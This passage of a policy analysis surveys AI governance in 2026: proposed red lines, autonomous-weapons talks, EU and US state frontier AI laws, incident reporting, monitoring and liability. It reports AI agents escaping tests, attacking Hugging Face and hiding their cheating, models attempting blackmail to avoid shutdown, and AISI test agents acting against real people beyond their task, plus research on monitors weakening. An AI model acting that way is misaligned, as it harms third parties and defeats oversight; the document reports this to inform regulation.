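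The campaign gives examples of red lines without endorsing any specific one. Its examples of uses to ban include AI control of nuclear launches, lethal weapons without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, and systems that pretend to be human. Its examples of behaviours to ban include help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication without permission, and systems that people cannot shut down immediately.

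Leaving the list open surely made the Call easier to sign, but it left the hardest work to diplomats. One example is a ban on cyber agents that find and exploit unknown flaws systematically faster than defenders can repair them. That threshold depends partly on the defenders, so a banned agent could become legal once software companies repair flaws faster. Banning "superhuman persuasion", another example, would require an accepted way to measure how persuasive a system is.

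The campaign reports that six workshops in five countries independently identified the same six concerns: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Encouragingly, officials from several governments took part. But people who attend a workshop on red lines are more likely than most to favour them, and agreeing on a topic is much easier than agreeing on a prohibition. A March 2026 report in which the OPCW began to list ways that people could misuse AI for chemical weapons may be more useful, because a specialised body can probably draft a precise rule sooner than a general conference on AI.

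Red lines on behaviour raise the same problem of proof as the conditional treaty. Supporters want developers to show in advance that a system will stay within the lines, but the article on the OECD's website concludes that developers of today's language models "probably" cannot. A strictly applied ban could therefore stop the release of every current frontier model, which a government would not expect if it had signed up only for a narrow ban on biological weapons.

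The campaign hoped states would endorse a first set of red lines at the Delhi summit in February and start treaty talks by the end of the year. In September The Next Web noted that no such agreement existed, and the declarations governments issued in the autumn do not contain one either.

### The UN human rights chief's threshold

Volker Türk, who heads the UN's human rights office as High Commissioner, said in a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026) reports that Türk wanted the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines, with independent verification. Including supply-chain countries is sensible because some, such as the Netherlands, could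 affect AI development without training any frontier models.

An automatic ban on any model that escapes or attempts blackmail would be easy to understand but hard to apply. Whether a model escapes depends on how well its developer contained it, so a weaker model in a careless test could be banned while a stronger one in a secure test was not. Several laboratories have published evaluations in which models attempted something like blackmail, usually in fictional situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. If such results led to a ban, developers would have a reason to run gentler tests. It would probably work better to investigate any escape or blackmail attempt and require the developer to keep the model offline during the investigation.

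Türk's open letter a week later moved in roughly this direction. He called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and asked countries with frontier companies to make them report serious incidents, to verify AI capabilities and to require human rights due diligence, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). These are mostly duties for developers rather than bans. Neither the High Commissioner nor the Human Rights Council can impose them on a state.

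### Autonomous weapons: a majority without a treaty

Autonomous weapons are a useful test of whether states can agree to prohibit a use of AI, because governments have discussed them for more than a decade. UN guidance defines them as weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers.

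Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision.

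*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal weakened during the week. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the successive drafts are informative whether or not one supports a treaty.

| Time | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
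| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The final text gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft the instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to start by 2026.

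Russia argued that the laws of war already cover such weapons, and in the last hours it reportedly refused to accept the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The United States preferred voluntary norms. Because Russia refused, the United States never had to decide whether to block the text, and it is hard to say whether it would have.

The Russian argument has some merit. Existing law already forbids attacks, with any weapon, that target civilians or cannot distinguish them from soldiers. But most governments at the conference replied that this law was not written with automated targeting in mind. A commander can obey it by judging each attack, and it is unclear what judging means if the machine picks the target an hour later.

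### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The United States and China have agreed on a limit for the most destructive weapons. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The one-sentence statement is not a treaty, and it neither defines control nor provides for inspections.

The 2024 statement by the United States and China covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had also promised human control over actions critical to informing that decision and carrying it out. Both countries would therefore still be keeping to the 2024 statement if an AI system analysing radar data wrongly reported an attack and left a president a few minutes to decide. Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, was not involved in the statement.

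The major powers accepted a principle in both the Geneva talks and the nuclear statement, but neither principle is binding. In 2019 the parties to the weapons convention, including the United States, Russia and China, endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which says that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The Geneva talks count as a failure and the nuclear statement as a success only because the major powers were asked to turn the principle into law in Geneva and not in the nuclear case.

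The two cases still differ in what states would give up. A leader gives up almost nothing by making the nuclear promise, because no president wants to hand the most important military decision to a machine. But autonomous weapons are useful to armies now. A drone that can find its own target keeps working after the enemy jams its radio link, so a ban would take away something that commanders want.

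A ban is also easier to define for nuclear weapons, because a decision to launch is a single event and few people have the authority to make it. Other weapons have varying degrees of autonomy, from a missile that follows a heat source to a drone that searches a district, and states disagree about where human control ends.

The need for consensus among 128 parties made agreement in Geneva harder, but it was probably not the main obstacle. Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere by majority, as governments did for landmines in 1997, and Løvold concludes that they now have to. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty and would probably stay out of the new one, though the new treaty might still create a norm.

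### Which bans have the best prospects

The comparison suggests seeking bans on things that powerful states do not want to do themselves and that negotiators can define fairly easily. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Candidate ban | Do major powers want to keep the option? | How easy is it to define? |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI to make biological weapons | None openly | Fairly easy, thanks to the existing convention |
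| Letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons | Apparently not | Fairly easy for the decision, harder for AI advice |
| AI systems that copy themselves without permission | Probably not | Moderate |
| AI attacks on power grids and other infrastructure | Yes, at least in wartime | Moderate |
| Mass surveillance | Some do | Hard |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | Hard |

Amodei proposes starting with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Even rival states should be able to agree to this, because almost every state has already renounced these weapons. For the same reason, the ban would change little unless it came with a rule for developers whose models could help make them. Governments would then have to decide how much help is too much, and the trial by Hong and colleagues shows that this help is hard to measure even in a careful experiment.

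A ban on AI self-replication is the most promising of the new bans. No government has an obvious interest in software that spreads beyond its control, and senior Chinese and American scientists have jointly called for a red line against self-replication. But intelligence services already use malicious programs that spread from computer to computer, and they might want AI versions that do so on command. A ban limited to copying "without permission" would allow this, so more states might sign it, but it would leave some of the most dangerous systems legal.

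## What must developers and deployers do before harm occurs?

Apart from bans, most proposed rules for developers and deployers would require due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, not guaranteeing that none occurs. For example, the text of New York's frontier AI law published by the New York State Senate calls for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

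The required steps change as a model moves from training to use. A hypothetical example is a Californian company that has yearly revenue of $2 billion, trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and plans to sell it in New York and Europe.

### Training and internal use

Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training its model will take more than 10²⁵ FLOP, possibly before training starts. It also needs a plan for which dangerous abilities to test for, when to test, and which results would make it add safeguards or stop. The EU's code of practice for complying with the Act calls for light tests at set points during development and a full assessment before release. California and New York require large developers to publish their plans and can fine those that don't follow them.

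Once a model is trained, someone may try to steal its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, listed 38 ways to do so and defined five levels of security. The first level stops amateurs, the third should stop organised criminals and most insiders, and the fifth should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. RAND thought no company could reach the fifth level without years of work and help from security agencies.

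Some useful precautions are simple. A company can keep few copies of a model's weights, give few employees access to them, and limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. At one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte of weights takes more than eleven days, which gives the company time to notice. The same limit would slow an AI agent that tried to copy itself to an outside computer.

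The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and the hardware they run on. Under the code, developers should at least protect against insiders and against outside attackers other than states. California and New York only require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. None of these rules clearly requires security that would stop a foreign intelligence service, even though a rival state has the strongest reason to steal a model. The duty to protect a model's weights ends when the developer publishes them.

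Employees will probably use the model before any customer does. An agent that writes the company's code may have access to its source code, its chips and perhaps the model's weights, so a test just before release comes too late to catch risks that arise before then. California and New York therefore make large developers assess catastrophic risk from internal use. Companies must send New York a summary of any such assessment every three months, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also sees risks emerging during development, but in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) it offers to help write good practice and says it does not want to impose requirements.

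### Release

Before release, the company would repeat its tests on the finished model and let outside evaluators run their own. California and New York require companies to report how far outside evaluators took part, so a company can comply by reporting that none did. The European code asks for independent evaluation unless the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed, or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

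The Commission can also evaluate a model itself. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can be fined just for blocking an evaluation or giving misleading answers. The power to fine should help the Commission get access faster. Before it had that power, it spent months asking Anthropic for access to Mythos, which the company granted only in June 2026.

Both states then require the company to publish a transparency report covering the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer's report must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessment. The system card that most large developers already publish is enough if it contains this information. New York lets a company remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, provided it justifies the cuts and keeps records.

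### Incidents, whistleblowers and shutdown

Suppose the model is on sale and one of its agents breaks into a hospital's network. New York gives the developer 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", and California gives it 15 days. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European code requires a first report within two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as stolen weights, and ten days for a death.

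The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. In New York, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a rival state copied a company's best model and no one was killed or injured, the company would not have to report it under this rule. California's definition is nearly the same. Developers must also report a model that deceives them, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

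OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so the state laws would probably have required a report only if the agents' attempt to hide their cheating counted as dangerous deception. New York's new regulator can add reporting requirements, and sensible first additions would be stolen weights and escapes that hurt nobody. IRMI, an insurance publisher, notes that members of the public will also be able to report incidents, and that reports must include whether the company was using the model internally. The public channel is useful when the victim notices an incident before the developer does, as in the Hugging Face case.

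Employees may also know of a danger that their employer has not reported. California bars frontier developers from punishing staff who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage safety incidents, so it may not cover an engineer on another team. New York's law has no section on whistleblowers, so they have to rely on general employment law. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

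Finally, the developer must be able to shut the model down. This means being able to stop every running copy it controls and cancel the passwords its agents hold on other people's systems, with someone on call who has the authority to do both. None of the European, Californian or New York rules clearly requires this for a frontier model in training, though the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market. California's SB 1047 would have required a full shutdown capability, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Soares (2026) notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that American lawmakers are again proposing a "kill switch". The clearest promise of one so far is in the Paris Declaration, which is voluntary.

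### What deployers owe

A deployer cannot inspect how a model was trained or repair its weights, so its duties concern how the model is used. A bank that lets an agent handle customers' payments decides which accounts the agent can reach, how much money it can move without approval, and who monitors it. The bank can also keep logs, stop the agent, and tell the developer when something goes wrong.

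Existing law requires only part of this. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that New York's law does not regulate deployers as a separate class. According to Soares, deployers in the EU have had to label deepfakes and some other AI content, and tell people when they use emotion recognition, since 2 August 2026. These duties have exceptions for purely personal use and for deepfakes that are evidently artistic or satirical. One of Soares's sources observes that people may no longer recognize a joke as one after someone reposts it elsewhere.

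The EU's stricter duties apply to deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. These deployers must follow the developer's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if it seems dangerous. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. Whether they apply depends on the system's purpose, so an agent with broad access to a company's computers may fall outside the high-risk list.

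A deployer that retrains a model can take on a developer's duties. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the compute used to train the original model. Most businesses that customise a model use far less than that, as do most people who strip the safeguards from an open-weight model.

### The binding rules compared

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Regulator | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
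|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and others the Commission selects | Evaluate models, reduce large-scale risks, secure weights, report serious incidents | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; the fullest duties need revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish transparency reports, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
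| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Much the same, with faster incident reports and disclosure of major owners | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| China, generative AI measures | Services offered to the public, whatever their compute | Assess security and register before launch if the service can sway public opinion; control and label content | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws | In force since August 2023 |

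The imaginary company falls under both state laws and the AI Act. For one violation, California could fine it up to $1 million and the EU up to about $60 million. For a company that earns $2 billion a year, the Californian fine is hardly a deterrent, and bad publicity may be a stronger one.

The AI Act has a general tier below the one in the table. Developers of ordinary general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP lose that exemption and must also meet safety duties. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the dangers these duties cover, including CBRN incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

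Signing the code is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed, according to Soares, while Meta has not. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. The AI Office had 145 employees in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, the group that graded companies' safety frameworks, wants the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, and it may have to with so few staff.

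The two state laws are similar because New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, insisted on it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul signed a broader bill in December 2025, complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", and signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned it with California's. Both laws count a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

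China's pre-release requirements are the strictest, but they cover frontier risks the least. A company whose public chatbot could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. A national standard specifies the test questions the company must prepare and the share of answers that must pass. Most of the risks listed in the standard concern illegal or politically unacceptable content, discrimination and privacy. The measures set no threshold for dangerous capabilities and exclude models that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

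The United States has no comparable federal law, and Congress is considering very different proposals. In October 2026 Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the draft would not require evaluators to be licensed, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

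The court requirement in Anthropic's draft puts the burden of proof on the government, and the "imminent" standard is hard to meet because a model's danger is often uncertain until somebody misuses it. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took the opposite approach in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, or pay at least $1 million a day. Bills that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

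### Testing and the research exemption

The EU may soon find out whether its rules apply before a model is on the market. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, recounts a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's escapes. The investigations could open in December or January. So far the Commission has only requested information, and it is still assessing the replies.

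The EU AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

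Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before the developer places it on the market. Without this exemption, a university might need a full risk assessment before it could find out what its model does, and companies would have a reason to experiment less. But the drafters probably had contained experiments in mind, and agents that can reach the internet can harm strangers during a test.

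To get around the exemption, the Commission could check whether the companies were testing models they had already released in Europe, because the duty to reduce a model's risks continues after release. It could also argue that the companies were testing "in real world conditions", which Article 2(8) does not exempt. That argument looks weaker, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the agents to attack Hugging Face.

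Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code supports this reading, since its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to assess risks throughout development. But the code only helps a company show that it complies with the Act. It cannot create a duty that the Act excludes, so a court might side with the companies.

California's and New York's laws cover models in internal use, but they require an escape that injures no one to be reported only if it involves dangerous deception. The European code counts serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents even if nobody is hurt, but it may not apply until release. A rule that covered internal use and counted serious breaches that hurt nobody would have applied to the Hugging Face attack. It could exempt most research by applying only to models above the compute threshold,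 and only when they can act on outside systems.

### Whether tests can carry this weight

Nearly all these duties depend on tests. A framework sets out which results would count as dangerous, a transparency report summarises the results, and a regulator reads them. If the tests miss a danger, a company can comply fully with the law and still release a harmful model.

Oversight after release was supposed to make up for this. A developer can run a monitor, usually another AI model, that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning and blocks anything that looks harmful. In a May 2026 report, AISI found that such techniques largely worked but depended on features of current models that might not last. The report identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse.

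In December the institute published an update based on its tests of models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. Monitoring still helps, but a law that only requires a company to have a monitor could become a formality. A better law would require the company to show regularly that its monitor catches misbehaviour that testers have planted.

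Companies' monitoring can also have ordinary flaws. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions that the evaluation group METR and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

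Testing can cause harm, even when a government does it. In August AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute could resume most testing by October. Any law that requires companies to admit evaluators should therefore also set security rules for the evaluators.

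### What METR could see and could not publish

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows how useful outside evaluators can be and how much a company can still keep from the public. METR, a non-profit, wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, regulators have less time between models.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the project for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, but did not try out the unreleased models. Their main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

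The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many test scores. On this index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, but was quite unsure. Better scores on defined tasks may not carry over fully to messier work.

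Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its broad conclusions, describe what was missing, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

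Anthropic's reason is fair, because publishing the details of faster research could intensify the race that many safety rules are meant to slow. But the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check would have tested a claim the public cares about, but METR could not insist on it because the arrangement was voluntary. METR also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

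Outside review was still useful. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. The August report had a subtler problem. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a best estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said that a figure above two was plausible.

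METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement was consistent with that number, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close it was. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought they already had. On 10 November Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

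Regulators could deal with the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny by reading documents that the public cannot see. Under New York's original bill, the public would have seen a redacted safety plan, while the attorney general could have read the full one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final law lets companies submit their internal-risk summaries confidentially, but a summary reveals much less than METR saw. The Commission can demand documents, though it would need enough experts to understand them.

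### The burden on small firms

Euronews (2026) reports that technology companies have repeatedly criticised the AI Act for making them spend money on lawyers instead of engineers. The complaint is stronger for small companies, because writing a framework or securing a data centre costs a firm with one model nearly as much as it costs a firm with ten.

Compute thresholds would largely spare small companies from these duties. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, the computing for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run would cost roughly $5 million, and for a 10²⁶ FLOP run about $54 million. A small company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model would fall far below both thresholds. But a well-funded start-up could cross the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and it could then be fined up to €15 million for a violation even if it had almost no revenue.

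California and New York protect start-ups better by adding the revenue test. A developer above 10²⁶ FLOP but below $500 million in revenue must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but needs no framework. But revenue has little to do with danger. A laboratory could raise billions from investors, train one of the world's most capable models, sell nothing, and avoid the duty to plan for catastrophe. A test based on spending on computing would cover that laboratory and still exempt small firms.

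Small firms can also be victims of a large developer's mistakes. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, complained in July that Europe had answered the Hugging Face attack with "silence".

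## Who answers for harm, and in which courts?

A single incident involving AI can lead to four kinds of legal action, in different courts and with different things to prove. A small firm that loses its data to somebody else's AI agent has to bring a civil claim against whoever caused the harm to get compensation. Regulators can fine a company for breaking a rule even if nobody suffered, but a fine does not compensate the firm that lost its data. Prosecutors can charge individuals with crimes, and in some countries companies too. One state can also hold another responsible under international law.

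To prove negligence, a victim has to show that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused the harm. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if they took reasonable care. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is liable to anyone the animal hurts. The victim still has to prove that the tiger caused the injury. If several defendants are jointly and severally liable, the victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that defendant has to recover the others' shares from them. This matters most when one defendant is rich and the others are poor or can't be found.

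### An attack across three countries

Suppose a company in country A publishes an open-weight model. A hobbyist in country B retrains it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and posts the new version for free. A criminal, also in B, uses that version to break into a hospital in country C and lock its records. The hospital loses €20 million, and a patient dies after an ambulance has to go elsewhere. C belongs to the EU, but A and B do not.

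| Who might answer | Under which law | What the other side must prove | Where the case may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker | Criminal law; civil claim for damages | Deliberate intrusion; for homicide, that the attack caused the death | Nobody identifies the attacker, or B refuses extradition |
| The hobbyist | Criminal law on helping a crime; negligence | Knowledge or intent for the crime; carelessness for negligence | No link to the attacker, and little money |
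| The developer | Negligence; EU product liability | Carelessness, or a defective product | A stranger committed the crime with an altered model |
| The maker of the hospital's software | EU product liability | A security flaw that made the software defective | The hospital had not installed an available update |
| State A or B | International law | Failure to take reasonable steps | No court has jurisdiction |

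Someone who attacks a hospital's computers is plainly guilty of breaking into them, but it is harder to prove that the attack caused a patient's death. In 2020 a patient died after a ransomware attack forced an ambulance to bypass the university hospital in Düsseldorf. German prosecutors considered a charge of negligent homicide but dropped it because they could not show that the delay had caused the death.

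Prosecutors would struggle to charge the hobbyist. A person is usually guilty of helping a crime only if they knew about it or intended to help, and the hobbyist may never have heard of the attacker. Laws against making criminal software would apply more easily if the hobbyist had advertised the model for ransomware.

The developer has the money, so the hospital would probably sue it for negligence. The hospital could argue that a careful company would have tested how easily users could remove the safeguards, and would not have published the weights. The developer would reply that the attacker could have used another model. The claim may fail if an equally capable model without safeguards was already available, because the attack would have happened anyway.

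The developer would also blame the criminal. Courts often hold that a stranger's deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, but they are less likely to do so if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A claim that the developer assisted the attack looks even weaker. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against American gun makers because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they aided illegal sales. Unlike AI developers, gun makers also have a federal law that protects them from most such suits.

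### What the EU's new directive would change

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. Models already on sale by then stay under the 1985 rules, unless an update changes a model so substantially that it counts as a new product.

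The hospital would get nothing under the directive, which compensates only individuals and does not cover data used for professional purposes. The patient's heirs could claim for the death, and a health insurer that had paid for treatment might take over part of the claim.

They would first have to deal with the directive's exemption for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This would protect a university that published a model for research. A company that gives away weights to attract paying customers is a harder case, because the directive treats a free product as commercial if the supply has a business character. The company's licence may also be too restrictive for the model to count as open-source.

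The next question is whether the product is defective, meaning that it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, judged partly by its foreseeable uses. The preamble links foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which does not describe an attack on a hospital. The heirs could answer that a court must consider all the circumstances, including how easily users can remove the safeguards.

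The developer could also say that the model was safe until the hobbyist changed it. The directive allows this defence unless the change was within the manufacturer's control, and changes the manufacturer authorises count as within its control. A licence permitting any modification might therefore count against the developer. A ban on removing safeguards would help the developer in court, even if few users obeyed it. The hobbyist would probably escape liability, because a person who modifies a product is liable as a manufacturer only if they supply it commercially.

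The heirs may have a better claim against the company that made the hospital's software. Under the directive, a security weakness can make a product defective, and a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The company whose product the AI attacked could therefore be more exposed to liability than the AI's developer.

The directive does make evidence easier to get. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose documents, and it presumes a defect if the defendant refuses. In technically difficult cases, the court can also presume the defect, or its link to the harm, if the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions. Companies liable for the same harm are jointly liable, and neither contracts nor national law can limit what they owe the victim.

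### The directive that the EU withdrew

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for fault-based claims. It would have let courts demand evidence from AI companies and presume causation under certain conditions, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* explains. Unlike the product rules, it would also have helped organisations such as the hospital.

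The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would probably drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). It dropped the proposal that October. Even with the presumption, the hospital would still have had to prove that the developer was at fault and that the model's output led to the damage.

The Hugging Face attack revived the question of AI liability. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament want a new liability act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, would extend it to testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, also considers the AI Act sufficient, according to *Is Europe Ready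 for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

The AI Act provides for penalties against companies but gives victims no right to damages. The product liability rules also do little about accidents in testing, since a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. A European company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on ordinary national law, so the critics seem right that there is a gap.

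### Winning in one country and collecting in another

The hospital can usually sue where the damage occurred, so a court in C might hear the case and apply C's law. But if the developer has no assets in the EU, the hospital must ask a court in A to enforce the judgment.

The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 would be of limited help. The United States has signed but not ratified it. For injuries and damaged property, the convention's main rule requires the harmful act to have taken place in the country that gave the judgment, but the developer published its weights from A. The EU's product rules partly avoid this problem, because victims can also sue an importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

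Suing in the developer's own country makes it easier to collect damages, but the court may decline the case. After gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, victims sued the American parent company, Union Carbide, in New York. The court sent the case to India, where the company settled for $470 million.

The Canadian province of British Columbia took this route on 21 September 2026, when it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco over a school shooting that February. The province alleges that OpenAI's safety staff wanted to alert the police about the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, but the company's leaders overruled them (Bot Mutiny, *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). Its attorney general says OpenAI refused to share the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). An American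 court could order the company to hand it over. But OpenAI ran ChatGPT itself and could read the attacker's conversations, whereas the developer in the hospital case cannot see what people do with copies of its weights.

### What the American cases test

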